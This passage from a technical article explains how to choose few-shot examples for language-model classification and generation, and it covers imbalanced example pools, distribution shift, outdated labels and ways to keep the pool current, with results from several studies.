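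Reasoning models can still gain a lot from examples on such tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. A review with mild complaints could get three or four stars, and examples show which rating customers tend to give. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 also tends to follow the prompt over what it learned in training when the two conflict. This helps when the labels follow a private rule, but it could make a wrong label more harmful. The model also behaved erratically when the prompt was too long.

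None of these experiments tested essay marking or writing in a house style, but the reasons for using examples in those tasks are similar. An editor at the online shop may find it easier to supply five good product descriptions than to explain what makes them sound right. But a model may copy features of those descriptions that the editor never meant as part of the style.

### Unwanted copying

In Ge and colleagues' tests on MATH, many of the correct answers used about 100 tokens of reasoning when the prompt included five worked solutions. They attribute this to the models imitating the length of the examples. Reasoning that short can be enough for an easy problem but too little for a hard one.

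*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian model, describes the same problem in evaluating base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning. Longer solutions in the examples generally raised scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems. For harder problems, the developers left out examples so that these would not set the length of the models' reasoning. But two of the base models they compared, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse without examples, so neither kind of prompt was fair to every model.

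Models can also copy wording and intermediate steps from the examples, as they did in the tests by Wang, Liang and colleagues. A model writing product descriptions might repeat a phrase such as "perfect for rainy days" in every text, or give a new toy the age range from an example. Examples that differ in length, wording and product leave fewer accidental patterns to copy. The instructions can also specify which features to follow, such as tone and spelling, and require all facts to come from the new product's data.

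In classification, the equivalent problem is majority-label bias. If the shop balances its examples to reduce this bias, it can state in the instructions that about 5% of searches are *help*. It can also run the same inputs with two different label balances in the examples. If the share of *help* answers changes noticeably, the model is still relying on how often each label appears in the examples.

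### What developers recommend

Developers of reasoning models have generally advised starting without examples. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's advice from the time of its o1 and o3-mini models: "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". OpenAI recommended examples mainly for more complex output requirements. Wang, Liang and colleagues note that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without examples because it was concerned that they would lower the model's scores.

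More recent guidance gives no single rule for all models. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, which recommends GPT-5.5 as a default, warns that reasoning models and other models might need different prompts. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 describes behaviours developers may notice, such as more concise writing, and suggests a prompt for each. Anthropic's guide for Claude, in contrast, recommends three to five examples.

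The advice conflicts less once the purpose of the examples is clear. For a mathematics problem, the prompt for a reasoning model should start with only the question and a description of the answer format. For the shop's searches, a few labelled cases are worth testing from the start, because the model has no other way to learn the shop's unwritten rules. In both cases, the team should count badly formatted replies separately from wrong answers. If examples reduce only the formatting errors, a clearer format instruction, or software that restricts replies to the allowed labels, may work as well with a shorter prompt.

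## When the data in use differ from the pool

In most of the experiments so far, the pool and the test inputs came from the same collection of data. In practice, an organisation may label a pool once and use it for years, while the inputs and sometimes the correct answers change. This difference between the pool and the data in use is called distribution shift.

Suppose the online shop labelled its pool last year and three things have happened since:

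- The shop has started selling houseplants, so customers type searches such as "monstera in white pot". The labelling rule is the same, but the pool has no searches about plants. This is a change in P(x), how common each input is.
- A courier strike has raised the share of *help* searches from 5% to 30%. The searches within each class look the same as before. This is a change in P(y), how common each label is.
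- The shop has added a balance checker to its gift-card product page, so "gift card balance" now belongs in *product*. This is a change in P(y | x), the rule that links an input to its label.

| Change | Fixed global set | Local examples |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Still shows the format, the labels and the general rule, but nothing about plants | The nearest searches in the pool, however distant |
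| Class frequencies | The same mix of labels as before | Neighbours whose labels reflect the old frequencies |
| Labelling rule | Wrong only if one of its examples falls under the new rule | Several close matches, all with the old label |

Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the closest examples in the pool even when none are similar to the input. With string matching, the closest match to the search "monstera in white pot" might be "monster truck in white". Distant examples can hurt performance. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs in their examples with unrelated sentences, their models usually lost several points. A well-chosen fixed set can hold up better. Chang and Jia's film-review examples, for instance, still helped on longer reviews. But retrieval can use a labelled plant search as soon as it enters the pool, while a fixed set has to be rebuilt to include it.

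A change in label frequencies affects retrieval even when every label in the pool is correct. Near an input x, the share of pool members with label y is proportional to P(x | y) P(y), where P(y) is the label's frequency in the pool. Suppose wording like "lego parcel" is three times as common in *help* searches as in *product* searches. If the pool is 5% *help* and 60% *product*, the ratio of *help* to *product* among the neighbours is 3 × 5 to 60, or one to four. If searches during the strike are 30% *help* and 40% *product*, the ratio among real searches with similar wording is 3 × 30 to 40, or more than two to one. The neighbours therefore include more *product* examples than *help* examples, although *help* is now the more likely label.

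Retrieval does worst when the labelling rules have changed. Suppose the pool has 40 old examples about gift-card balances, labelled *help*, and five new ones, labelled *product*. If all 45 are equally similar to a new search, three retrieved examples will all have the outdated label about 70% of the time. Because the three agree, the model is then likely to give the wrong answer confidently. With a fixed set of examples, someone could correct the one relevant line.

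### Pools with few examples of some classes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, measured the effect of skewed class frequencies. They built pools with imbalance ratios (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) of 1, 10, 50 and 100, using two datasets of product and business reviews and two topic-classification datasets. The test sets had equal numbers of each class.

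The table shows average accuracy for OPT-6.7B with eight examples. ConE selects examples using the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how well it predicts a text. ByCS tests each candidate in reverse, with the test input as the example and the candidate as the question. The last column includes a correction explained in the next part.

| Selection | Ratio 1 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
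| Random | 47.7 | 38.0 | 47.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3 | 46.8 | 51.9 |
| Determinantal point process | 58.5 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Vote-k | 58.1 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| ConE | 57.4 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| ByCS | 58.4 | 45.8 | 51.5 |
| Average | 56.4 | 45.1 | 50.8 |

All six methods lost 10 to 13 points. The paper's first version gave lower scores for nearest neighbours, 49.92% and 39.62%, but the relative loss was also about a fifth. Using 16 examples instead of eight raised the average at ratio 100 by only 1.6 points. On the news dataset, most of the loss came from the rare classes, business and science.

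The rare classes also had fewer examples in these pools, which could have caused the loss by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore ran another test that kept the number of rare-class examples fixed and added examples only to the common classes. In one topic dataset, the common classes grew from 50 examples each to 5,000. Adding these correctly labelled examples still reduced accuracy significantly. A shop that adds every labelled search to its pool could have the same problem, because most of the new examples will belong to the common classes.

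Larger models lost less. On the news dataset and one other, OPT-6.7B lost 14.4 points at a ratio of 100, while Llama-3-70B lost 8.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 6.9.

These losses were measured on balanced test sets. If real inputs were as skewed as the pool, mistakes on rare classes would hardly affect overall accuracy, but the model would still do worse on those classes. When Gao and colleagues made the test sets skewed too, F1 averaged equally over the classes fell from 64.3 to 45.4.

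### Weights for class and content

The obvious remedies helped little, if at all. Repeating the rare examples until the classes were the same size raised the average at ratio 100 from 45.1% to 46.3%. Repetition adds no new information, and copies of the same example can take up several places in one prompt. Taking equal numbers of examples from each class lowered the average to 42.5%, because it forces less relevant examples into the prompt. On a naturally skewed set of comments labelled by emotion, F1 was about 32 without any remedy, 33.7 with repetition and 34.2 with random deletion of common examples.

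Gao and colleagues derive their own correction from the expected error in use. Let M be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An average over the pool equals the average over real inputs if each case counts in proportion to how much more common it is in use:

error in use = average over the pool of M · P_use(x, y) / P_pool(x, y).

The ratio splits into two factors, one for the class and one for the content within the class:

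P_use(x, y) / P_pool(x, y) = w · r = w + β,

where w = P_use(y) / P_pool(y), r = P_use(x | y) / P_pool(x | y) and β = w(r − 1).

The class weight w corrects for a difference in how common a label is, and the conditional bias β corrects for a difference in what the inputs with that label are about. During the courier strike, *help* searches go from 5% to 30% of all searches, so w is 6. Suppose delivery problems also go from 40% to 80% of *help* searches. Then r is 2 and β is 6 for those searches, and their total weight, w + β, is 12. Calculating the weight directly also gives 12, since *help* searches about delivery problems have gone from 2% to 24% of all searches.

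Weighting cannot correct for topics that are missing from the pool, such as houseplants. Their share of the pool is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

In practice, nobody knows P_use(x | y), so the method works as follows:

1. Set aside a small labelled set with equal numbers from each class, 100 examples in the main tests.
2. Calculate a class weight for each label from the number of its examples n in a pool of N: w = (1 − α) / (1 − αⁿ), with α = (N − 1)/N.
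3. Search for the value of β for each class that gives the fewest errors on the set from step 1.
4. For each test input, multiply every candidate's similarity by w + β for its class, and take the highest scores.

The method follows only loosely from the formula, which weights the cases on which the error is measured, whereas the method weights the candidates for the prompt. In effect, the method uses a small balanced set to tune one multiplier, β, per class, so it can't distinguish delivery problems from other *help* searches.

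That tuning is important because the class weights alone can outweigh similarity. In a pool with 600 *product*, 350 *browse* and 50 *help* searches, the weights are 0.0022, 0.0034 and 0.0205. A *help* example with a similarity of 0.10 then outranks a *product* example with 0.90, and most prompts would contain only *help* examples. This may be why class weights alone lowered F1 on the emotion comments to 30.3, while the full method raised it to 36.7.

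The full method raised average accuracy at a ratio of 100 by 5.7 points with eight examples and 5.4 points with 16. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 5.46 points, from 37.83% to 43.29%. More than half of the gain with eight examples came from the news dataset, where accuracy rose by 13.2 points.

Calibrating the output probabilities is an alternative to the correction. On the news dataset with 16 examples, the best of three calibration methods scored 75.6% at ratio 100, about the same as the correction's 75.3%. But when the pool was balanced, calibration lowered the score by 5 to 9 points, while the correction hardly lowered it. Both methods still score considerably lower than with a balanced pool, so labelling more rare cases is worthwhile where they can be found.

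### Inputs unlike anything in the pool

Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, tested examples on unfamiliar kinds of input, using posts from Twitter and search engines that promote illegal goods and services. Mistral-7B labelled each post *illicit* or *benign*. For each of 12 categories, they compared prompts with no examples, with 64 random examples that left out the category, and with 64 random examples that included it. The table shows the percentage of each category's illicit posts that the model found.

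| Category | No examples | Category left out | Category included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1 | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Weapons | 66.0 | 79.3 | 93.9 |
| Money laundering | 84.9 | 76.0 | 91.2 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| Black-hat advertising | 72.6 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 91.9 |

Leaving the category out reduced performance by less than six points in seven of the 12 cases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that examples generalise well to new categories. On average, however, examples of other categories gave less than half the gain of examples that included the right one. In three categories, they did worse than no examples at all. Examples about drugs and weapons may have led the model to apply *illicit* too narrowly and miss posts selling fake followers.

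These scores also don't measure false alarms, because each test set contained only illicit posts. Adding examples lowered the model's accuracy on benign posts from 87.9% to 84.3%, so it raised more false alarms.

Wu and colleagues also report 92.6% accuracy on a mixture of posts from both platforms, using 32 retrieved examples. Two classifiers, each built for one platform, scored 73.3% and 83.4%. Half of the paper's labelled data came from Twitter and half from search engines, so the examples apparently covered both platforms, while each classifier had learned from only one. The result therefore supports collecting a varied pool. Although the paper presents it as generalisation across platforms without adaptation, it gives little indication of how retrieval would do on a third platform.

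Their test on unfiltered Twitter posts shows how a change in class frequencies affects precision, the share of flagged posts that are illicit. The model found 92.4% of the illicit posts, but its precision was only 68.7%, compared with 91.1% in the balanced mixture. Precision inevitably falls somewhat when illicit posts become rarer. A model that finds 92% of them and wrongly flags 8% of benign posts has a precision of 92% when half of all posts are illicit, but only 56% when a tenth are.

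### Familiar parts in new combinations

An input can also be new because it combines things that appear only separately in the pool. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) tested this in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, using requests that a model had to turn into formal commands. Some requests in the pool were to create calendar events and others were about an organisation's structure, while every test request combined the two, such as "Can you make a meeting with David Lax's reports?"

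Their method, Cover-LS, selects examples for the parts of the command that the answer will need:

1. A smaller model, T5, fine-tuned on the pool, writes draft commands for the request.
2. The method breaks the drafts into parts of every size, from single functions to large nested structures, and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. For each part not yet covered, it retrieves the most similar request whose command contains that part. It then drops from the pool all examples with the same command structure as the chosen one.

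A simpler version covers the words of the request and needs no drafts. The table shows the percentage of commands that Codex got right with 24 examples. Each score comes from three runs on 100 test requests. The last row shows an ordinary test, with the same kinds of requests as the pool.

| Combined requests in the pool | Nearest neighbours | Covering words | Cover-LS | T5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
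| 0 | 17.0 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 34.5 |
| 16 | 35.7 | 51.3 | 58.3 | 39.0 |
| 32 | 50.3 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary test | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 88.5 |

The choice of method made little difference on the ordinary test. On combined requests, choosing examples that together covered the parts of the request beat choosing the nearest neighbours by up to 23 points, because the nearest neighbours tended to repeat one half of the request and omit the other.

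Cover-LS almost always failed when the pool had no combined requests. T5 had not been trained on any and got none right, so its drafts probably left out parts that the examples needed to cover. Choosing examples that cover the words in the request, which doesn't require a trained model, still worked about a third of the time. Any selector trained on the pool, including the trained retrievers described earlier, could fail in a similar way on new kinds of input.

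Adding 16 labelled combined requests to the pool helped about as much as switching from nearest neighbours to word coverage. Doing both worked much better than either change alone.

On a synthetic dataset whose test commands contained structures missing from the pool, nearest neighbours scored 61.8%, random examples scored 69.4%, and examples chosen to cover words scored 78.1%.

### Answers that go out of date

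The clearest measurement of outdated answers comes from agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) had agents do the same tasks, such as paying a friend identified by phone number, six times in simulated apps. The agents stored their results and retrieved them the next time. After the third round, the researchers changed the underlying records without telling the agents, for instance by giving the phone number to someone else.

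Across 700 tasks, the success rate of agents with memory fell from 83.4% to 18.4%, while agents without memory succeeded 68.9% of the time. When the answer to a question had changed, an agent with an earlier answer in memory repeated it every time. Agents with memory acted on the wrong target 143 times, for example by paying the wrong person, while agents without memory did so once.

These agents faced exactly the same task again, which made them especially likely to follow outdated memories, so the size of the drop doesn't predict how much a classifier would lose. But the mechanism is the same as in the "gift card balance" example, and good retrieval makes the problem worse.

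Ren and Zhang had much better results when each memory included the facts its answer depended on and the agent checked those facts before reusing the memory. The success rate after the change was then 70.6%, and each success cost about a quarter less than without memory. In longer tests with several changes, a fuller version of the method beat memories with fixed expiry dates by 19 points. A classifier can't look up whether a shop has changed its rules, but the shop can record which rule each label depends on.

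*StreamTab* (2026) is relevant to how often old examples should be replaced. Its model predicts which members of a network will interact next, using labelled table rows in its context much as a language model uses examples. Refreshing those rows during the test period raised average precision by up to 2.3 points over a fixed set, and on two datasets the advantage grew with time. In other tests, the gain was close to zero or negative.

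Keeping only the newest examples can fail when an earlier pattern in the data returns. In *Recall or Relearn?* (2026), a context with only the most recent rows gave 17 to 51% accuracy just after such a return, while old rows from the same pattern gave at least 99%. Mixing rows from different patterns could remove this gain. Emptying the context when the change was detected also worked, because two new batches were enough to fill it. Old examples are therefore most valuable where new labels arrive slowly. The shop could archive its Christmas searches in January and restore them in November.

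Text classifiers also do worse as language and subjects change. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, trained classifiers on older documents and tested them on later ones. Between older and later documents, F1 fell from 59.3 to 52.9 for clinical notes, from 81.1 to 64.5 for European laws, and from 62.4 to 45.9 for computer science abstracts. Classifiers trained on the later documents scored 72 to 86 on them, so the later documents were not simply harder. These classifiers were fine-tuned, and a prompted model might lose less because it relies less on the old data.

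*Examples as the Prompt*, a paper from Amazon, says its mixed prompts can adapt to distribution shift, but no experiment tested this over time. A proper test would split the labelled searches by date, with those before a certain day in the pool and later ones in the test set.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that learn from rewards in their context, lists comparisons that would suit such a test. They include prompts with no examples, only recent ones, the full history, random ones, and deliberately outdated ones. If the model does worse with outdated examples than with none, the old labels are misleading it.

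### Keeping the pool up to date

Each example should include the date of its label and the version of the labelling rules that applied. When a rule changes, the shop can then find the affected examples and relabel or archive them. Deleting all examples above a certain age would also remove valid examples of rare cases. When two examples are almost equally similar to the input, retrieval can rank the newer one first. That would put the five new gift-card examples ahead of the 40 old ones until someone relabels the old ones.

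A similarity threshold handles inputs unlike those in the pool. The system uses a local example only if its similarity to the test input is at least some value τ, and otherwise relies on the global examples alone. Similarity scores differ between embedding models, so τ has to be chosen for each model. A team can do this by running its tuning inputs with and without local examples, grouping them by similarity to their nearest neighbour in the pool, and setting τ at the level below which local examples stop helping.

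The team can use the same similarities to check whether inputs are moving away from the pool. It records the distance from each new input to its nearest pool member and compares these distances with those for ordinary earlier inputs, which must not be in the pool or their distances would be zero. Liu and colleagues instead measure the distance from the centre of the old data, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction. If the pool has several clusters, an input can be close to that centre but far from every example, so the distance to the nearest example is the better guide for retrieval.

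They also flag inputs on which the model is uncertain and inputs with terms that were rare in the old data. Either signal can help in choosing what to label next. Their distance and terminology rules always flag the top 10% of inputs, so the rules would need a fixed threshold instead for the number flagged to show whether the data have changed.

To follow class frequencies, the team can count the model's answers, but it has to allow for errors. If the model finds a share r of true *help* searches and wrongly gives that label to a share f of the others, the share of *help* answers is q = rπ + f(1 − π), where π is the true share. Therefore

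π = (q − f) / (r − f).

If r = 0.90, f = 0.02 and 28% of the answers are *help*, the true share of *help* is about 30%. This estimate assumes that r and f have stayed the same, but they may not have if the searches within a class have changed too.

The global set also needs rebuilding from time to time. The team can choose a new set by clustering recent inputs and compare it with the old one on recently labelled data. Replacing the set every few weeks adds little to the cost of caching, but it changes the prompt for all inputs, so it is worth doing only if the new set scores better.

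Suppose the shop receives 2,000 searches a week. Before it sold plants, 5% had no neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.60, which would be 100 a week. This week, there are 200. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 10, so something has changed. The shop labels all 2,000 searches and tries several approaches, with these invented results:

| Approach | Right, of 1,800 with a near neighbour | Right, of 200 without | Accuracy |
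|---|---|---|---|
| Global examples only | 1,548 | 140 | 84.4% |
| Global and local examples for every search | 1,656 | 120 | 88.8% |
| Local examples only above the threshold | 1,656 | 140 | 89.8% |
| The same, after adding 50 labelled plant searches from earlier weeks | 1,656 | 170 | 91.3% |

The threshold gains one point by leaving out misleading examples. Adding 50 relevant examples gains a further 1.5 points, because about half of the distant searches are about plants and now have useful neighbours. The shop could have found those 50 by labelling a sample of the searches that fell below the threshold.

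Now suppose the rule for gift-card balances changes, and 60 of the 1,800 searches with near neighbours are about them. The model labelled 57 correctly under the old rule but gets only three right under the new one, so accuracy falls by 2.7 points to 88.6%. The distance to the nearest neighbour does not change, so the searches neither cross the threshold nor trigger the alarm. To detect such a change on its own, the shop has to keep labelling a random sample of new searches and compare each new label with those of its nearest old examples. A sample of 200 would contain about six searches for gift-card balances, and nearly all their labels would differ from their neighbours'. Relabelling the 40 old examples would then recover most of the loss.
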